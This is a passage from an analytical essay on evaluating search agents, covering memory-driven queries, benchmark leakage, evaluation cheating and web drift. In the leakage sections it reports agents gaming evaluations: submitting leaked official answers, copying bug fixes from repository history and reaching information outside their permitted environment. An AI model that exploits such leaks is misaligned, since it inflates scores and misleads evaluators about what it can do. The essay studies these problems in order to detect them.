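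"Dependence on memory" is an odd description of this result, because an agent that depended on its memory would have kept its answer, and these agents mostly gave theirs up. The result is consistent with an agent that looks for confirmation before committing to an answer, but users may well prefer such an agent to one that presents an unsupported guess as the result of research.

The default search prompt also discouraged guessing. It told agents to cross-check sources, answer once they had enough information and "avoid unsupported speculation", whereas the closed-book prompt demanded a guess. A model that followed both prompts would therefore score lower in the blocked condition, even with the same knowledge. Fan and colleagues report the share of correct answers but do not separate wrong answers from refusals.

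Some evidence suggests that unhelpful documents make models decline to answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open-weight models BrowseComp-Plus questions that the models had already answered wrongly from memory, again without search tools. Without documents, Gemma declined to answer 8.5% of the time and Qwen3.5 2.0%. With documents that were probably on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the model's earlier one, these rates rose to 57.8% and 41.8%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never declined. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt repeated the earlier wrong answer in all of the runs without documents but in only three quarters of the others. Declining was sensible here because the model's own answer was wrong, but in the blocked condition a model that declines loses points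 whenever its guess would have been right.

Caution would have to be extreme to explain the whole drop. If MiniMax M2.5 reliably knew 44.5% of the answers, it would have to withhold or lose a known answer in about 95% of attempts to score 8.0% on pass@4. If it instead had a 13.7% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, it would have to lose about 85% of its correct guesses.

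The remaining documents, many of them hard negatives, probably caused some of the loss. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how easily agents follow misleading documents in small fictional worlds, where memory doesn't help. The first page of results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one supporting neither. Putting the document for the wrong answer first, instead of the one for the right answer, made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. The tenth had too many missing responses to judge. MiniMax M2.5 showed the largest effect and also lost the most in the blocked condition. That may be a coincidence, because the fictional documents were only about 18 words long.

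A person with access only to near misses might also settle on one, but Fan and colleagues did not test people in this condition. Evaluators could separate the explanations by repeating the blocked runs, once with the closed-book instructions and once with random documents in place of the hard negatives.

### Where queries start and whether agents use the evidence

In the third diagnostic, Fan and colleagues traced whether the key information in each query first appeared in the model's own reasoning (model-originated) or in a search result (retrieval-originated). For every model, more than half the queries were model-originated. The share grew during a run and passed 60% in later rounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, which reproduces the chart, puts the share in later rounds at 70% to 80%.

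A model-originated query can come from an inference rather than a remembered answer. If a page names the town where an author worked and the model infers the likely university, the university's name first appears in the model's reasoning. Agents can also search from a guess deliberately. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes agents that follow different hypotheses in separate branches, then check each candidate against all the conditions in the question.

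The method fails if agents mainly look for evidence that supports their guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this bias outside web search. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer before the search began. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not measurably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The two GPT models often failed to retrieve the evidence against the suggestion, perhaps partly because a keyword search that includes the suggested name favours pages that mention it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the opposing evidence but still often followed the suggestion. The problem may be smaller in ordinary searches, since hypotheses that the models produced themselves had smaller and less consistent effects.

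Fan and colleagues also measured how often models used supporting evidence that a search had returned. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds. The rate was 24.7% for GLM 5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

These rates are surprisingly low given other results on the same benchmark. *AtlasNav* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% when an agent has brought all the evidence for a question into view, which is close to GPT-4.1's score in the oracle condition. The counting method may explain part of the difference. If each retrieval counts separately, an agent that finds the same page four times and uses it once has a rate of 25%. A page may also support a clue the agent has already solved.

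Some evidence goes unused because the agent never reads it. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the answer at the top of an agent's first results, the agent often did not open it. Giving the agent the decisive passage directly, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even with that passage, Nemotron used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs. Neither leaving the page unopened nor running out of searches shows that the agent preferred its own memory.

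They tested that preference more directly by supplying the same passages with and without the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation. When the wrong answer was worded confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, even though the passages contained the right answer. So at least one model sometimes keeps an earlier answer despite contrary evidence.

Agents can also trust search results too much. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrases of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the true source in place. The agents, built on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, switched to the false claim on 58% to 73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The paraphrases filled the top results, and the agents tended to stop before they reached the true source. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) warns that an early document can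 similarly steer a research agent's later queries and lead it to stop before it finds counterevidence. A higher share of retrieval-originated queries is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

### Questions about the previous 90 days

To keep models from answering from memory, Fan and colleagues had professional annotators write 335 new questions, each with at least one clue from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The annotators started from events in six databases covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sport and earthquakes. The researchers had already filtered out widely reported events, which models might have picked up in later training, and facts that could still change, such as a film's total earnings. This filtering reduced 459,000 news articles to about 1,000.

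A separate team checked the questions. Verifiers followed the cited pages to confirm each answer, and examined alternative answers that four language models had proposed in eight attempts each. Three people tried to solve each question with web search, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Verifiers also rejected a question if they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones.

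That last check shows that a clue is recent, but not that a solver needs it. One question asks for the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. The recent clue concerns a 2026 flaw whose severity score is 0.7 points lower than the older one's. But the question also mentions that attackers can use two PHP files with very similar names, which might be enough to identify the older flaw. Still, few questions can be answerable from memory, because every model scored below 2% closed-book.

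With search tools, the models scored as follows, averaged over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
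| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

Fan and colleagues describe the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in their table range from 13.8 to 35.8. Many runs on BrowseComp ended after a few turns, as one would expect if the agent only needed to confirm a guess, but these short runs largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

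The new questions could be harder, so another group of annotators tried both benchmarks with web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' scores drop because the models lose the advantage that memory gave them.

### Whether lost memory explains the drop

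If lost memory were the main cause, the models that knew the most BrowseComp answers should have lost the most points, but the results barely show this. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% closed-book, about twice GLM 5.0's score, but lost only 2 points more. GLM 5.1 scored 23.3% closed-book and lost more than MiniMax M2.5. Six models are too few to be conclusive, and MiniMax's closed-book score may reflect varied guesses more than the other models' scores do. Still, the results count against the paper's claim that the models with the most inflated scores lost the most points.

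The two benchmarks differ in other ways besides the age of their facts. LiveBrowseComp draws on a narrower set of sources, and a search engine may not yet have indexed obscure pages from the last few weeks. All the LiveBrowseComp runs used one search service, serper.dev, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that another might give different results. Questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents, for instance if a person can use a database's own search form and the agent can't. BrowseComp scores may also be too high because some of the answers have leaked onto the web.

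The change in rankings depends largely on DeepSeek v3.2, which was last of the eleven models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.74 between these two benchmarks, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Recalculating the first correlation from their table gives 0.77 with all the models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. That model's scores of 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH may come from another harness, since they are identical to figures that Wang and colleagues took from developers' reports.

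Other benchmarks built on recent facts include *LiveSearchBench* (2025) and *LiveNewsBench*, but EvoBrowseComp is the closest to a replication. Language-model agents wrote its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. On the English questions, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 23 to 28 points below their developer-reported BrowseComp scores. This supports the finding that scores fall on fresh questions, but people solved only 24% of the English questions within two hours, so greater difficulty could partly explain the drop. DeepSeek v3.2 did not repeat its rise on LiveBrowseComp, where it led GLM-5 by 9 points. On EvoBrowseComp it scored 23.0%, against 39.2% for GLM-5.

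Rankings based on fresh material can still depend on the harness. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question, while LiveBrowseComp allowed 250 steps. Under the 40-call limit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% at high reasoning effort but 16.5% at maximum effort, where it exceeded the limit on about three quarters of the questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came fifth on LiveBrowseComp, also scored 16.5% in Wang and colleagues' test and tied for last place.

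## When retrieved information is leakage rather than skill

A search agent can get a correct answer from memory, from evidence, or from a copy of the test. Many benchmarks are public, and people repost their questions and answers on other sites. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Perplexity's agent Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to a question, found the official answer in an uploaded copy of the test, and gave that one instead.

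Han and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI use the term search-time contamination for cases where a search returns material from the test itself that gives clues to an answer. Training contamination happens earlier, when test questions get into the data a model learns from. The model can then give the answers even in a closed-book run, because they are in its weights. Search-time contamination is an environmental cause, and it disappears if the evaluator turns off search or removes the page with the leaked material. Writing new questions prevents only training contamination, because an agent with search can still look up an answer that someone posted yesterday.

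### Whether a found answer should count

An agent that finds a published explanation of a drug interaction helps a doctor who asked about it, but finding the same explanation during a test of clinical reasoning defeats the test. Whether a found answer is leakage therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. CAISI's *Background*, part of the same November 2025 write-up, adds that a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or knowing that it did anything wrong. Either way, cheating makes the measurement invalid and puts models that keep to the intended method at a disadvantage.

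CAISI uses a broader term, solution contamination, for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. This information may or may not come from a web search. For example, a programmer can read documentation and old forum posts, but not a correction that a colleague will write next month. By this standard, a forum thread about the same error is fair on a test of everyday programming but would be leakage on a test of unaided reasoning.

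Deciding what agents may look up in a particular test can take several attempts. In CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. CAISI's instructions originally banned looking up any further details of the flaw. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new instructions let agents download and inspect the software's source code, as human researchers would, but still ban looking up published analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks.

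### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

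About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were contaminated for each of the three agents. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are open only to users who request access, but other people had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of them had also removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data.

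Han and colleagues detected these copies by looking for "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name in each web address. This method misses copies on other sites or under other names. It can also flag unrelated pages, since "hle", short for Humanity's Last Exam, also appears in words like "athlete". The risk also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

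To measure the effect of the leaks, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the contaminated questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. If a share L of all questions leaked, and the agent's accuracy on them is a₁ with the leak and a₀ without it, then

inflation of the whole score = L × (a₁ − a₀)

For Humanity's Last Exam, the estimated inflation is 0.034 × 15, or about half a point, equivalent to about 13 of the 2,500 questions. CAISI's *Background* cites the fall of about 15% without explaining that it applies only to the contaminated questions, so a reader could easily overestimate the effect thirtyfold. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter at the top of a leaderboard, but their example, o3's 2.2-point lead over o4-mini, is about four times the estimated inflation.

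### What the five search conditions isolate

Blocking one site leaves open whether other pages leak answers. Han and colleagues therefore ran the full benchmarks under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent can search | What the condition helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| No search | Nothing | The total contribution of search, proper or leaked |
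| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except that site | The contribution of that site |
| Only Hugging Face | That site alone | How much the agent can gain from that site when it has no other sources |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | The contribution of later pages, including copies and discussions of the test |

Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of this gain. GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, which suggests the agents could answer most of its questions without looking anything up.

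The date cutoff lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, though they stayed well above the scores without search. Han and colleagues think copies and discussions published after the benchmarks' release may explain part of the drop, but the cutoff also removes legitimate pages that appeared later. Perplexity's filter relies on the dates recorded for each page and may let undated pages through, so some leaks could remain.

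The condition with only Hugging Face is also hard to interpret because the site hosts legitimate material as well as leaks. An agent that scores higher there than without search may not have used leaked data. Han and colleagues treat the condition as an upper bound on leakage from the site, because an agent confined to Hugging Face may find copies that it would miss in an ordinary search.

### Why leaked and unleaked questions are hard to compare

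A simpler way to look for inflation is to compare accuracy on leaked and unleaked questions from a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on the contaminated questions and Sonar Deep Research over 20. These gaps can differ from the effect of the leaks because the two sets of questions may not be equally difficult. If u is the agent's accuracy on the unleaked questions, then

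a₁ − u = (a₁ − a₀) + (a₀ − u)

The first term on the right is the effect of the leak. The second is the difference the two sets would show without the leak. A single run gives a₁ and u but not a₀, so it can't separate the two terms.

Contaminated questions can be harder or easier than the rest. An agent searches longer on a hard question, so it has more chances to find a copy of it. But a well-known question may appear on many sites and also in the model's training data, which would make it easier even without search. On GPQA, Sonar Deep Research did no better on contaminated questions than on the rest, yet its accuracy on them fell when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face. The contaminated questions were probably harder for it, and the leaks had hidden this.

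Blocking the source is the stronger design because it estimates a₀ on the same questions. However, the effect can look too small if the agent finds another copy elsewhere, or too large if the agent loses access to useful pages on the blocked site. Some answers would also change between runs without any blocking, and each agent had at most 86 contaminated questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so an evaluator would need several runs with and without the block to measure the effect precisely.

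### Three levels of leakage in medical tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, point out that retrieving a page from a benchmark's repository doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. They distinguish three levels of leakage and detect each in a different way:

- Benchmark metadata leakage means that search results include addresses associated with a test. A program compares each address with a list of patterns, such as benchmark names and exam-preparation sites.
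- Question-context leakage means that a page contains the question's wording or specific context, such as the article on which the question was based, but not the answer. The program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer leakage means that the question and its correct answer appear together. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the retrieved text and judges whether it contains both.

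The answer detector seems fairly reliable. On 160 questions that people also checked, it found 83% of the leaks with no false positives. The address patterns, however, include all of GitHub and words as common as "question" and "test", so many flagged addresses may have nothing to do with a benchmark.

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. The last column below shows its score with search on the questions where it retrieved no flagged address.

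| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | No search | With search | With search, no flagged address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.47% | 87.34% | 90.24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 91.96% | 94.86% | 94.24% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.15% | 76.17% | 74.38% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.00% | 91.28% | 92.78% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 15.44% | 24.83% | 20.78% |
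| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.45% | 40.61% | 37.64% |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on HLE-149, a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure appears to be the difference between the score on all the questions (24.83%) and the score on those with no flagged address (20.78%). But the agent retrieved a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have missed all three without the leaks, they added only about two points. The rest could come from question difficulty or chance, since only 77 questions had no flagged address and the standard error of their score is about 4.6 points.

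For MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same subtraction implies that contamination hurt the agent, which is implausible. The agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the questions, yet its overall score is 2.9 points lower than its score on the questions with no flagged address. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are equally difficult, and that assumption probably fails here.

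Comparing the questions with and without leaked answers gives a different result. The agent answered about 95% of the MedMCQA questions correctly when the answer had leaked and about 85% of the others. If it would also have scored 85% on the leaked questions without the leaks, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.5 points. If it would have scored only 72.47%, its score without search, they raised it by about 5.4 points. Both figures still depend on guesses about a₀, which Wang and colleagues could have measured by blocking the leaking pages and rerunning the same questions.

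### How soon a correct answer follows a leak

Wang and colleagues also examined when leaks occurred during a run. They used a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of an event, such as a death, changes over time. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer, and time is the number of turns:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

The hazard h(t) is the chance that an agent that hasn't yet reached the correct answer does so at turn t. Each x stands for one level of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 when that kind of leak first occurs. The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard when no leak has occurred. For each level, exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that, after such a leak, an agent that hasn't yet found the answer is twice as likely to reach it on the next turn, with the other levels held constant.

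The hazard ratio for leaked answers ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE-149, where so few leaks occurred that the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32.4. For flagged addresses, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks. This is more likely because agents come across such addresses on questions they are already struggling with than because seeing the name of a test makes them worse at answering.

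The model accounts for timing, so it doesn't attribute an answer the agent reached at turn three to a leak at turn ten. But it has no term for question difficulty, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing different questions.

Comparing the agent's answers just before and after a leak avoids that problem, because the question stays the same. On MedMCQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% within one turn of a leaked answer. Wang and colleagues count a turn without a stated answer as wrong, so part of this rise may come from agents that hadn't stated an answer before the leak. The rise is still strong evidence that the agent adopts leaked answers. It doesn't measure how much leaks inflate the score, because the agent might have found many of the same answers later by itself.

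### Why frequent leaks can have little effect

Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so even a leak for every question could have added only three points. The share of leaked questions is therefore a poor measure of score inflation unless the evaluator also knows how the agent would have done without the leaks.

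Valyu Deep Research, an agent that searches curated sources, visited no such pages on the same 100 questions. Wang and colleagues then tested Valyu on PubMedQA, which takes its questions from research papers in PubMed, a database the agent can search. They report a leakage rate of 78% in the main text but 65% in the appendix.

Whether this counts as leakage is debatable. PubMedQA normally supplies a paper's abstract and asks what the research found. An agent that retrieves the abstract has done what a doctor would want from a literature search, and may have gained little that the test wouldn't have given it. But if the full paper states the conclusion, the agent no longer has to interpret the results. In that case, the score can show that Valyu finds relevant papers, but not that it understands them.

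### Coding tests that contain their own solutions

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched transcripts of its own past evaluations for solution contamination. Three language models rated each transcript, guided by the intended solution and examples of cheating. People then checked the successful cases that CAISI reports. Hamin and Edelman give the rates as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

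Agents succeeded by finding a published solution online in only about 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. GPT-5 did this three times and o3 once. The rate was about 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, where o3 read a newer version of the software in two of 498 tasks. CAISI had allowed internet access on that test so that agents could install software.

An agent may find the solution to a coding task in the files it is given, even without internet access. In SWE-bench, the agent works on a copy of a project's code from before the developers fixed a bug, but some copies also included the project's later history, which contained the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the fix in the history, noted that its own copy of the code lacked it, and reproduced it, including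 the explanatory comments. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the same leak later turned up in SWE-bench Pro.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leak in SWE-bench Pro raised affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. That is far more than CAISI's rate of 0.1%, but CAISI counted fixes that agents found online, on a different test and with older models.

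Gupta and colleagues also compared 66 published scores on four benchmarks with results from their own harness. Only five of the scores were clearly higher than their own, and four of those were on SWE-bench Pro. The leak may have raised some of these scores, but differences between harnesses could also explain the gaps.

### What is lost when evaluators close a leak

The obvious remedy is to remove the project's history, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harness that deletes all of it, leaving only the faulty version of the code. For some bugs, an older change may already show how to make the repair. A real developer could read that change, so it is fair information by CAISI's standard. Deleting only the history after the faulty version would preserve it, although the paper also treats such older changes as a leak.

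*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) takes a stricter approach, banning web access and two common ways of reading a project's history. If a harness can't enforce the history ban, the paper counts a successful run as failed when the agent breaks that ban. The paper acknowledges that without web access, agents may miss context that the bug report links to. The penalty can also be too harsh, because it would fail runs like those CAISI found, in which Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes but never at the fix for its own task.

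CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In tests of hacking skill, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites, because agents had legitimately used documentation and a database of factored numbers. Other evaluators were already running SWE-bench Verified offline, but CAISI learned this only from their published transcripts, since the benchmark's documentation had no clear rule on internet access. Evaluators have also caught agents getting test information from outside their permitted environment.

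### Leaked answers in Anthropic's BrowseComp runs

BrowseComp's answers have leaked too, although Han and colleagues recommended it as a better test for search agents than general exams. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check of the transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists two corrections that used different rules.

In the first case, several copies of the model worked together under a coordinating agent. The check flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%.

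The second case involved a single agent. The check flagged three answers that an earlier check had missed, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Each correction amounts to three questions out of 1,266, but marking a flagged answer wrong assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak. That assumption was false for eight of the 11 questions Anthropic reran. A rerun tests the assumption, but it also gives the agent a second chance at a question it might usually get wrong.

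For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks certain web addresses in advance and checks transcripts afterwards. The blocklist covers all of Hugging Face, several homework sites, copies of the benchmark's paper and one discussion thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviews every transcript, and people check the ones it flags. In February 2026, an improved version of this check found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

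Anthropic also described leaks that agents create themselves. Some shopping sites automatically turn each search into a permanent page with the query in its address, and search engines can list these pages. When an agent searches such a site for part of a BrowseComp question, it can leave a record of the clues it considered important or the answer it suspected. Agents in later runs found these pages, and one correctly inferred that other agents had worked on the same puzzle.

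These traces may contain wrong guesses, so they could mislead a later agent as easily as help it. It is unclear how much they affect scores. Blocking known addresses offers limited protection because each new query can create another page. The number of traces can also grow with every evaluation, so a model tested later may search a web that earlier tests have changed.

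## Whether a later score reflects a better model or a changed web

A stored set of answers to EverydayBench tasks scored 7.6 points lower within 30 days. The answers had not changed, but some of the web pages the grader used to check them probably had. Scores from different dates are therefore hard to compare, even when an evaluator keeps the model, harness and questions fixed. When a new model beats last year's score on the live web, the model may be better, or the answers may have become easier to find.

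### What can drift while the weights stay the same

Some changes to the web affect what an agent can find. A news site may publish an article that answers a test question directly, or a university may delete the staff page that held the evidence. A search engine may move a page from third place to thirtieth, and a site may start blocking agents. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search from images, notes that results also vary with the searcher's location and the search provider. It records the provider, time, queries and ranked results of each search. These records show whether a later agent got the same results, though they don't prevent the results from changing.

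Other changes affect grading. For example, a correct publication count can lose credit because the stored answer is out of date. *VistaHop* avoids this by putting a date in any question whose answer may change. If a grader instead checks answers against the current web, an answer that was right when the agent gave it may later be marked wrong.

Stored answers make it possible to separate the two kinds of drift. Let A(r, j) be the score of answers that the agent produced on date r and the grader judged on date j. Between an earlier date 0 and a later date 1,

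A(1, 1) − A(0, 0) = [A(0, 1) − A(0, 0)] + [A(1, 1) − A(0, 1)]

The first bracket keeps the answers fixed and changes when they are judged. The second keeps the judging date fixed and changes when the agent searched, and it also includes run-to-run variation.

### The same answers, judged a month later

Huang and colleagues measured the first bracket on all 77 EverydayBench tasks. The stored answers scored 68.98% when judged immediately, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain the fall, because five repeated judgments of another fixed run differed by less than one point. The likely causes are new prices, sold-out products and other changes to the cited pages. Some of the loss may come from pages that the grader could no longer open. Huang and colleagues treat a claim that cites such a page as unverified rather than false, but the missing support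 can still lower the score.

Three agents were each run twice, 30 days apart, and each run was judged promptly. Scores showed no systematic decline between the runs, and the ranking of the three agents stayed the same. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between two agents kept the same order, and chance alone would have reversed some of the others. The agents apparently found current information to replace what had gone out of date.

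An evaluator who compares a stored run with a new one should therefore judge each run on the day it was made. If the loss in this experiment is typical, judging both today would give the newer run an advantage of about 7 or 8 points over a run from a month ago. The experiment was too short to show what happens over a year, and all three agents used the same harness, Codex.

### When documents move and sites change their design

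A set of documents can change over a year and remain almost as useful. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared snapshots from October 2024 and October 2025 of ten code repositories related to LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. The study used 203 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and broke the answers into 640 key facts. LangChain's own repository shrank by 67%, but the 2025 snapshot still supported all but one of the facts. Much of the material had reappeared elsewhere, and the share of relevant documents in LangChain's repository fell from 50.9% to 24.8%.

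Kuissi and colleagues had a language model judge anew which documents were relevant in each snapshot. If they had kept the labels from 2024, a retriever that found a fact in its new location would have received no credit. The stability they report therefore depends on updating the labels.

The study tested 14 retrievers on both snapshots, which gives 91 pairs to compare. Only one pair changed order when the retrievers were ranked by recall among the first 50 results (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.978). When they were ranked by the share of key facts covered by the first 20 results, 14 pairs changed order (τ = 0.692). BM25's coverage fell from 57.6% to 48.9%, while that of the embedding retriever Qwen3 (8B) fell by less than one percentage point. The study measured retrievers by themselves, so it doesn't show how much of BM25's loss an agent could recover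 by rewriting its queries.

Sites can also change their design while their content stays the same. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate designs from different periods of the web, and kept the tasks and data fixed. When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that can read images, worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons and links, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the versions. When it read the page's code instead, its success rate varied only between 20.4% and 27.8%.

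The choice of input can thus make the same weights look fragile or fairly robust. The 18.8-point range shows that design alone can move a score, but it's a poor estimate of drift over one year, because the six designs cover decades of change and all the models tested were small.

### Running an old model again

The most direct control is to run an old, frozen model again on the new date, with the same harness, settings and questions. In an invented example, the old model scored 50% last year and scores 56% today, while a new model scores 68% today. Then

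68 − 50 = (56 − 50) + (68 − 56) = 6 + 12

If the change in the web helps both models equally, 6 points of the 18-point rise come from the environment and 12 from the model. This is a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change in a control (6 points) from the total rise (18 points).

The new model leads by 12 points today whether or not the condition holds. But the claim that it would also have led by 12 points on last year's web, with a score of 62%, depends on the condition. The live web has changed since then, so it can't be used to check this claim, but running the new model on a snapshot from last year could test it.

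The old model's 6-point gain is also uncertain. If the test has 400 questions and the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval extends from about −1 to 13 points. Using the same questions on both dates usually narrows the interval, but one run on each date may still not be enough to distinguish drift from chance. The control also doesn't show why the web became easier to search, because useful new pages and leaked answers would both raise the old model's score.

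The control works only if the old model is unchanged, and a model can change while keeping the same name. Open weights avoid this problem, but evaluators also need to preserve the software that runs them. A software update may have raised gpt-oss-20B's score in the repeated BrowseComp-Plus experiment.

### How frozen references worked with human judges

A large study of human votes, rather than of retrieval, shows how well frozen references can remove drift when it affects all models alike. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. A company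 tracking only this measure could have concluded that its unchanged model was getting worse.

A correction was tested on 18 frozen models with many votes. For each model, it used pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher votes had become each month, then subtracted this shared month effect from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Because each model's correction used only other models' votes, this is good evidence that most of the drift was shared.

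The same correction might remove less of the drift in a search test. Every model on Chatbot Arena faced the same voters, but two agents that write different queries can see different parts of a changed web. A new page may help only an agent that was already searching for the right name.

Relative judgments were steadier than absolute ones. In 2024, voters rejected both answers more often, but the share of decisive votes won by the stronger model showed no trend. Comparing an old and a new model on the same day has a similar advantage because both results depend on the same standard.

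A change of reviewers can also hide an improvement. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers scored some of the same batches of interviews, and their scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the trend in the agent's raw ratings flattened. The shared batches allowed Zhang and Esposito to adjust for the reviewers, and the adjusted ratings rose by 0.53 standard deviations over five months.

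### Trying to rewind the web

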